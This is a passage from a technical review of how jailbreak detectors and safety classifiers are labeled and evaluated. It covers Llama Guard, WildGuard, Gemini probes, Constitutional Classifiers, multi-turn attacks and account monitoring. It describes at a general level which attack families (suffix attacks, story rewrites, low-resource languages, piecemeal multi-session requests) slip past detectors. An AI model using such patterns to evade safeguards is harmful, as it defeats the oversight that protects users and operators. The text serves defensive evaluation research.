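| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama Guard, reading prompts | 22.7% | 70.4% |
| Llama Guard, reading responses | 22.5% | 22.5% |
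| WildGuard, reading prompts | 14.3% | 35.2% |

The perplexity filter, which looks for improbable text, let almost every attack through. Its attack success rate of 23.9% could look respectable to a reader who didn't know that the unprotected model's rate was 23.7%. (It can be slightly higher with the filter because some of the attacks adapt to the system they face.)

This test ran every detector on the same 1,000 JailbreakHub prompts, which allows a fairer comparison between attempts and successes. Llama Guard flagged 44% of the prompts before they reached the model, but the share that drew harmful output fell only from 7.8% to 6.2%, so it stopped about a fifth of the successes. WildGuard flagged 97% of the prompts and stopped about 95% of the successes, which shows that a detector's recall on attempts and on successes can be similar.

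The pass rate also changes meaning when a detector reads responses, because Wang and colleagues then count a pass only if the detector misses harmful content. A refusal that it correctly lets through does not count. When Llama Guard read responses instead of prompts, its pass rate fell from 70.4% to 22.5%, but the attack success rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Most of the apparent improvement came from the different treatment of failed attempts.

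*SelfGrader* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, also reports both rates, along with the false positive rate on benign prompts.

### Detecting attacks without claiming to prevent harm

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) make a narrower claim about their recall figures. They used four target models and 12 families of attack to test four detectors that rely on a target model's internal signals. They counted every attack prompt as a positive, whether or not the attack worked.

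They also ran automatic judges on the models' responses. They checked 40 responses that HarmBench's judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 contained harmful content that someone could act on. They therefore interpret recall as a measure of detecting attack prompts, not of preventing harmful output.

This caution matters because their recall figures are low. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of real users' benign prompts, no detector that used internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the 12 families. By the limits given earlier, such a detector could have missed every successful attack if 58% or fewer of the attacks succeeded.

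As in Karne's study, a detector with a high AUROC could still have low recall. On Llama 3, the MTK detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of suffix attacks, but caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. In a larger set of 850 requests with the same kind of suffix, it caught 0.7%, compared with 96.9% of the same requests without the suffix. If a test set mixed plain requests with suffix attacks, the detector's overall recall would depend mainly on the proportion of each.

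### What a paper has to report

Readers can recalculate every figure in the opening table if they know how many successes, failed attempts and benign prompts were in the test, and how many of each the detector flagged. Researchers who report these six counts don't have to settle the dispute over failed attempts, because readers can apply whichever rule they need. For AUROC, readers also need the three pairwise figures or the detector's individual scores.

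Readers can interpret the counts only if they know how the researchers separated successes from failures. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models, making 150 cases. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 as successes, a fine-tuned classifier counted 94, and a model using StrongREJECT's instructions counted 4. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A test that kept only successful attacks could therefore have 144 positives or 4, depending on which method judged the responses.

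The number of tries also affects the score. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on Vicuna, an attack based on rewriting led one based on nested stories by 32 percentage points. After they changed how many responses each attack was allowed and how the rewriting attack searched, it trailed by 50 points. They recommend that papers state their definition of success, give each attack the same number of responses, and use a judge whose accuracy has been checked.

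*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, measured against human labels, its judge wrongly marked 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones, rising to 33% in biology. At the overall rates, a judge would label about 17 of the 100 attacks in the worked example as successes. Two of those would really be failures, and about five real successes would be labeled failures. If failures counted as negatives, a detector that flagged those five would be scored as having five false positives.

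Researchers who report a false positive rate also need to describe the benign prompts and how they removed attacks from them. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy written instructions. At the same threshold, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the target model. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend measuring false positives on realistic traffic and reporting recall separately for each family of attack.

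The table shows what some of the main figures in these studies measure.

| Study | Failed attempts | Figure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues, blocking detector | Positives | 99.7% | Share of all attempts flagged |
| Piet and colleagues, monitor | Dropped | 95.9% | Share of successes flagged |
| Silverstein and colleagues | Dropped | 87.9% | Share of successes flagged |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | True positives if the output is harmless | 78% | Share of attacks without harmful output |
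| Tehabsim and colleagues | Positives | At most 41.6% | Share of all attempts flagged, averaged over families |

WildGuard's "attack success rate" is 1.2% in Silverstein and colleagues' test and 14.3% in Wang and colleagues'. The first figure is a miss rate for the detector alone, so it should be compared with Wang and colleagues' pass rate, which is 35.2%. That widens the gap, but Wang and colleagues' average includes attacks in Bengali and attacks spread over several messages, most of which WildGuard missed. On GCG, which both studies include, Wang and colleagues report a pass rate of 2%.

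## Which label suits which job in a deployed system?

An operator has to decide what the system should do when a detector flags something. It could refuse the prompt, cut off the response, count the flag against the user's account or add the case to a tally of failures. The best label depends on the job, because the most harmful mistake is different for each one.

| Job | Costliest error | Label that fits |
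|---|---|---|
| Block a prompt before generation | Refusing ordinary users, who send nearly all prompts | Attempt label |
| Stop a response midway | Flagging harmful text after the user has read it | Harmful output, judged together with the prompt |
| Find accounts that keep attacking | Banning someone with a legitimate purpose | Attempt label, added up over a user's conversations |
| Count how often safeguards fail | Overlooking a success, which nobody then investigates | Success label, applied to what the user received |

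### Blocking a prompt before generation

A detector that acts before the target model runs has no response to read, so attempt labels suit it. Developers disagree about whether it should flag attacks that the model would refuse, but missing such an attack does little harm as long as the model keeps refusing it.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built detectors for this job in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks from the prompt alone. Cybersecurity experts labeled the short attacks in the data, as well as "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. Neither label depends on whether Gemini would answer the request.

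The team did use responses to check one test set, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten attacks as stories. A rewrite can lose the harmful request, so an automated grader checked that the new prompts still drew harmful responses.

To set each probe's threshold, the team minimized a weighted error. The false positive rate on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, and the miss rate on attacks had a weight of 5. (False alarms on hard negatives had a weight of only 2, which affected the test score but not the threshold.) These weights seem to make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, but they apply to rates, and attacks are rare. Suppose a share *a* of *N* prompts are attacks. One more false alarm raises the false positive rate by 1/(*N*(1 − *a*)), and one more miss raises the miss rate by 1/(*Na*). A single missed attack therefore costs as much as

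(1 − *a*) / (10*a*)

false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, that is about 100 false alarms.

The table compares the probe that the team selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
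| Attacks in known jailbreak wrappings missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Both detectors missed far more of the rewritten attacks, which had been confirmed to draw harmful responses, than of the attacks in known wrappings. An average over all attempts would hide this gap, which may come from the difference in wording. A blocking detector trained on attempt labels therefore still needs to be tested on attacks that work.

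Kramár and colleagues got a lower error by sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Google has since put probes informed by this work into Gemini products.

### Stopping a response midway

A detector that cuts off harmful responses has to judge unfinished text, and the operator can't take back what the user has already read. False alarms on refusals matter little here, because the user gets a refusal either way.

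Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system for this job. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. They started from a "constitution", a written list of restricted kinds of content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted kinds, such as high-school chemistry.

A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, wrote queries covering both lists. It then wrote harmful and harmless outputs for each query. To vary these texts, the team translated them, paraphrased them and applied jailbreak techniques. The team also added pools of harmless data.

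The labels come from what the model was asked to write, so labeling doesn't require guessing a user's intent or waiting for Claude to fail. An input is positive if it requests restricted information, so the input label marks attempts. An output is positive if it provides restricted information, whether or not Claude would have provided it.

Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so Sharma and colleagues used another language model to filter out refusals. They report that stray refusals and off-topic answers can make the classifier worse. A refusal to a request for harmful output would probably be mislabeled as harmful. A refusal among the harmless outputs would be labeled correctly, but many such refusals could teach the classifier to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, a shortcut that Feng and colleagues found in WildGuard.

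Sharma and colleagues also recommend checking that the attacks used for training draw harmful responses from a helpful-only model. In the notation used earlier, a training attack *p* should have *y*(*p*, *h*) = 1, where *h* is the helpful-only model. This check removes attacks that garble the request too badly to be useful, but keeps attacks that Claude would refuse. It is a useful compromise between attempt labels and success labels because the result doesn't depend on Claude's safety training.

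The output classifier gives a score after every token. Let *y* be the label of a complete output of *T* tokens, and let *p*ₜ be the classifier's probability, after *t* tokens, that the complete output is harmful. The training loss is

λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), for *t* = 1 to *T*.

BCE is the cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no label. The next-token loss maintains the classifier's ability to predict text, and λ sets the weight of that loss. Minimizing the sum trains the classifier to predict the label of the whole output from every prefix, starting with the first token.

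This trains the classifier to predict whether a response will become harmful. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph about home routers, then one explains how to choose a strong password and the other explains how to get into a neighbour's network. The shared paragraph appears once with the label 0 and once with the label 1, so the loss on it is lowest when *p*ₜ is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the classifier would stop both responses before either contained anything harmful.

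During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each token's own score with the highest score so far. This matches the deployed system, which can't resume a response it has stopped. They made the change gradually because using the highest score from the start would let only the highest-scoring token affect training, which can make training unstable.

To find out whether the system stops responses soon enough, the team tested it on 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts. It blocked 96.7% of them. When only the output classifier had caught an output, the team cut the text where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model judged 117 of these shortened texts harmful. Counting them as failures raises the system's failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

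### Judging the output in the light of its prompt

Some harmful outputs look harmless to a reader who hasn't seen the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could use this to get past the output classifier. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the response alongside it as the response is generated. They didn't need to train a new model, because their existing input classifier also worked well on exchanges.

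Participants in a paid red-teaming program attacked both systems. The team counted a serious failure when one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, slightly less than half the rate. The exchange classifier also refused a smaller share of ordinary traffic (0.038%, against 0.073%), but cost about 50% more to run.

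The exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, while the older design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference matters little, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The small number of failures is a bigger problem for the comparison. If both systems had the same true failure rate and failures were independent, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 failures about one time in four. The result is encouraging but does not establish that the exchange classifier is more robust.

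To cut costs, the team also trained probes on the target model's activations. Each complete exchange in the training data has one label, which is positive if the exchange contains harmful content that calls for a refusal. The probe has to score every token, but the label does not mark where the harmful content begins.

The team's solution was to change how much each token counts in the loss. If *z*ₜ is the probe's score at token *t*, expressed as log-odds and averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the token's weight is

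*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ/τ).

The sum runs over all scored tokens, and τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Suppose a harmful response has only three scored positions, with scores of −4, −4 and 4, or probabilities of about 2%, 2% and 98%. With equal weights, nearly all the loss would come from the first two positions, even if the text there is harmless. With the new weights, each of those positions gets only 0.03% of the weight, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. If the same scores came from an entirely harmless response, the mistaken 98% would get almost all the weight, and the loss would be high.

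When the team tested the classifiers on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, they graded the harm in the complete response but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They note that this may underestimate the attack success rate. A flag on the last sentence counts as a successful defense, although the user would have seen everything before it. The earlier test on shortened outputs better measures how much harm reaches the user.

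Stopping a response after one flag also makes false alarms more likely in long responses. Responses in a sample of Claude.ai traffic averaged 607 tokens. If each token had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a false flag, the system would stop about 6% of harmless responses of that length. The real figure would be lower because scores on neighbouring tokens are correlated, but the calculation shows why the team averages scores before applying a threshold.

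The final system runs a probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. It refused 0.05% of production traffic and had one serious failure in about 198,000 red-team queries.

### Conversations of several turns

A user's intent may become clear only over several messages. Suppose a family tells its assistant not to reveal what Ana's birthday present is. That information stands in for disallowed content. Ana asks whether the present would fit in a drawer, and the assistant says no. She asks whether it has pedals, and the assistant says yes. She then asks whether it is a bicycle, and the assistant declines to answer.

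| What the annotator judges | Attempt label | Success label |
|---|---|---|
| The drawer question and its answer | Negative | Negative |
| The pedals question and its answer | Negative | Negative |
| The bicycle question and its answer | Positive | Negative |
| The whole conversation | Positive | Positive |

Every turn is labeled unsuccessful, but Ana now knows what she is getting. A judge who read only the last reply would record a failed attempt.

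Copying the conversation's labels to every turn could give the same text contradictory labels. If Ana's father asked the first two questions while choosing wrapping paper, they would be negative in his conversation but positive in hers. It is better to label each turn by what the conversation has shown so far. Ana's attempt label then becomes positive at the bicycle question, or perhaps at the pedals question. A flag at the bicycle question would record that she was trying to learn the secret, but it would come too late to protect it.

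Huang and colleagues found that studies of multi-turn attacks generally judge success by the final response alone, and they did the same in their own dataset. This is reasonable if the attack builds up to one decisive request, but it undercounts successes when the user collects the answer in pieces across several replies.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes pairs of conversations in which an assistant is asked to complete a series of small tasks. In the first version, the assistant completes them. The second version is the same until the tasks' harmful purpose is clear enough to justify refusing, and then the assistant refuses the next step. An account monitor should flag both versions, because the user's intent is the same. It is less obvious whether the second version should be labeled a successful jailbreak, since the assistant completed the earlier tasks.

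Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on multi-turn attacks that start harmlessly and become openly malicious, along with similar conversations that stay harmless. The probe they selected missed 26.3% of the multi-turn attacks, about three times its miss rate on short attacks, and flagged 11.5% of the harmless conversations. They did not study whether a detector could flag a conversation partway through, so these figures do not show how early it would detect an attack.

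### Finding accounts that keep attacking

Success labels are a poor way to find persistent attackers. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a user who makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of never succeeding. Success labels would miss that user, even though attempt labels would mark all 20 attempts.

Developers' rules allow them to act on failed attempts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking without permission, so an attack can break the rules even if Claude refuses it. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the policy, dates the latest revision to 12 November 2026. Anthropic can warn, limit, suspend or ban users whom it suspects of violations. Under the policy, however, running into a block is not in itself evidence of a violation, so a detector's flag can start an inquiry but is not enough to decide it.

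Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company warns users when it believes their prompts violate its policy. For API customers, warnings depend on violation thresholds across the whole account. Repeated violations can lead to a ban. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists attempts to get around safety filters as a reason for a warning, and covers both prompts and outputs.

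Some measures are less severe than a ban. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI can temporarily run extra checks on every request from an account after risky activity. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI blocks individual users of another company's product when it is highly confident of a violation. When flagged activity may involve violence, OpenAI reviews it in context because automated systems may not fully capture intent, according to *Our commitment to community safety*.

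Threat reports show why refused requests are useful evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company's models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and that most of the activity it disrupted consisted of innocuous-looking requests. In one case, the model refused direct requests for malicious content from users apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, so they generally asked for components instead. The refused requests could help an investigator understand what the components were for.

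OpenAI has also banned a user whose request its model refused. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the account. But the same person had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, so the case doesn't show that a single refused request is enough for a ban.

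The published totals also don't show how often refused requests lead to bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals. The bans cover every kind of violation, including the use of Claude from unsupported regions. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but that is not the error rate for all bans, because people who appeal are probably not typical of everyone banned.

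Adding up each user's flags can make a mediocre detector useful. Suppose a detector has 60% recall on attempts and a 1% false positive rate. An ordinary user who sends 500 prompts would get about 5 false flags, while an attacker who makes 40 attempts would get about 24 correct ones. A threshold of 15 flags would catch almost every such attacker and only about one such ordinary user in 5,000.

This calculation assumes that false flags are random, but they aren't. A security researcher may spend all day asking legitimate questions that resemble attacks, and the detector will make the same mistake each time. More flags would then make the operator more confident in a wrong conclusion. Anthropic lets users in some fields, including cybersecurity and the life sciences, apply for adjusted safeguards, which could help. Hard negatives from such users are especially useful for training.

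Attackers can also spread their work over separate conversations, each of which looks harmless. *Magnet* (2026) proposes tracking the capabilities a user has accumulated across sessions. The paper balances its test set of 336 scenarios with ordinary conversations and unsuccessful attacks. If the unsuccessful attacks count as negatives, the test suits a search for users who have obtained something dangerous. An operator looking for persistent attackers would need to count the unsuccessful attacks as positives.

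### Counting how often safeguards fail

Counting a detector's failures requires labels that show which jailbreaks succeeded, and the judge that assigns those labels must be independent of the detector. If the same automated grader did both jobs, it would block every response it considered harmful, and the count of failures would always be zero. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used human judges for this reason in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*.

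The count should also cover the whole system. During the red-teaming program for Constitutional Classifiers, one report at first seemed to show an attack that worked on all ten target questions. The output classifier had flagged the responses, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifier, which is fair for a test of the classifier, but an operator counting failures should include it because the user received the text.

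*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses a measure close to what an operator needs. It replays attacks by an automated red-teaming agent and reports the share of all attempts that both succeeded and would still be unflagged at the end of the successful turn. A flag raised by then is early enough for the operator to investigate the account, but the user may already have read the full answer.

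The number of successful jailbreaks also depends on how detailed an answer must be to count. None of the 113 reports in the Constitutional Classifiers program contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine contained more than six answers at that level, but none contained more than five that matched the unguarded model's full detail. Sharma and colleagues also found that the best reports mainly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to match many of the expected points. Some scores therefore overstate how useful the answers were to an attacker.

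The failure rate also depends on which queries are counted. Cunningham and colleagues divided serious failures by the number of red-team queries, leaving out users who had 5% or fewer of their queries refused by the classifier. This excludes people who were using the free access for other purposes. But a stricter classifier could push more users above that threshold, which would add their queries to the total and lower the failure rate without stopping any more attacks.

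A low count may only mean that the participants did not find the weaknesses. No participant in the program found an attack that made Anthropic's intermediate, two-stage system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

In live traffic, attackers don't report their successes, so the operator has to look for them among exchanges that no detector flagged. If reviewers read 3,000 of these at random and find no harmful responses, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. For a service with a million exchanges a day, that could mean about 1,000 failures daily. Reviewers can find more failures by concentrating on accounts with many jailbreak attempts, but to estimate the overall rate they also need to sample the other accounts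 and weight the results to match the traffic.
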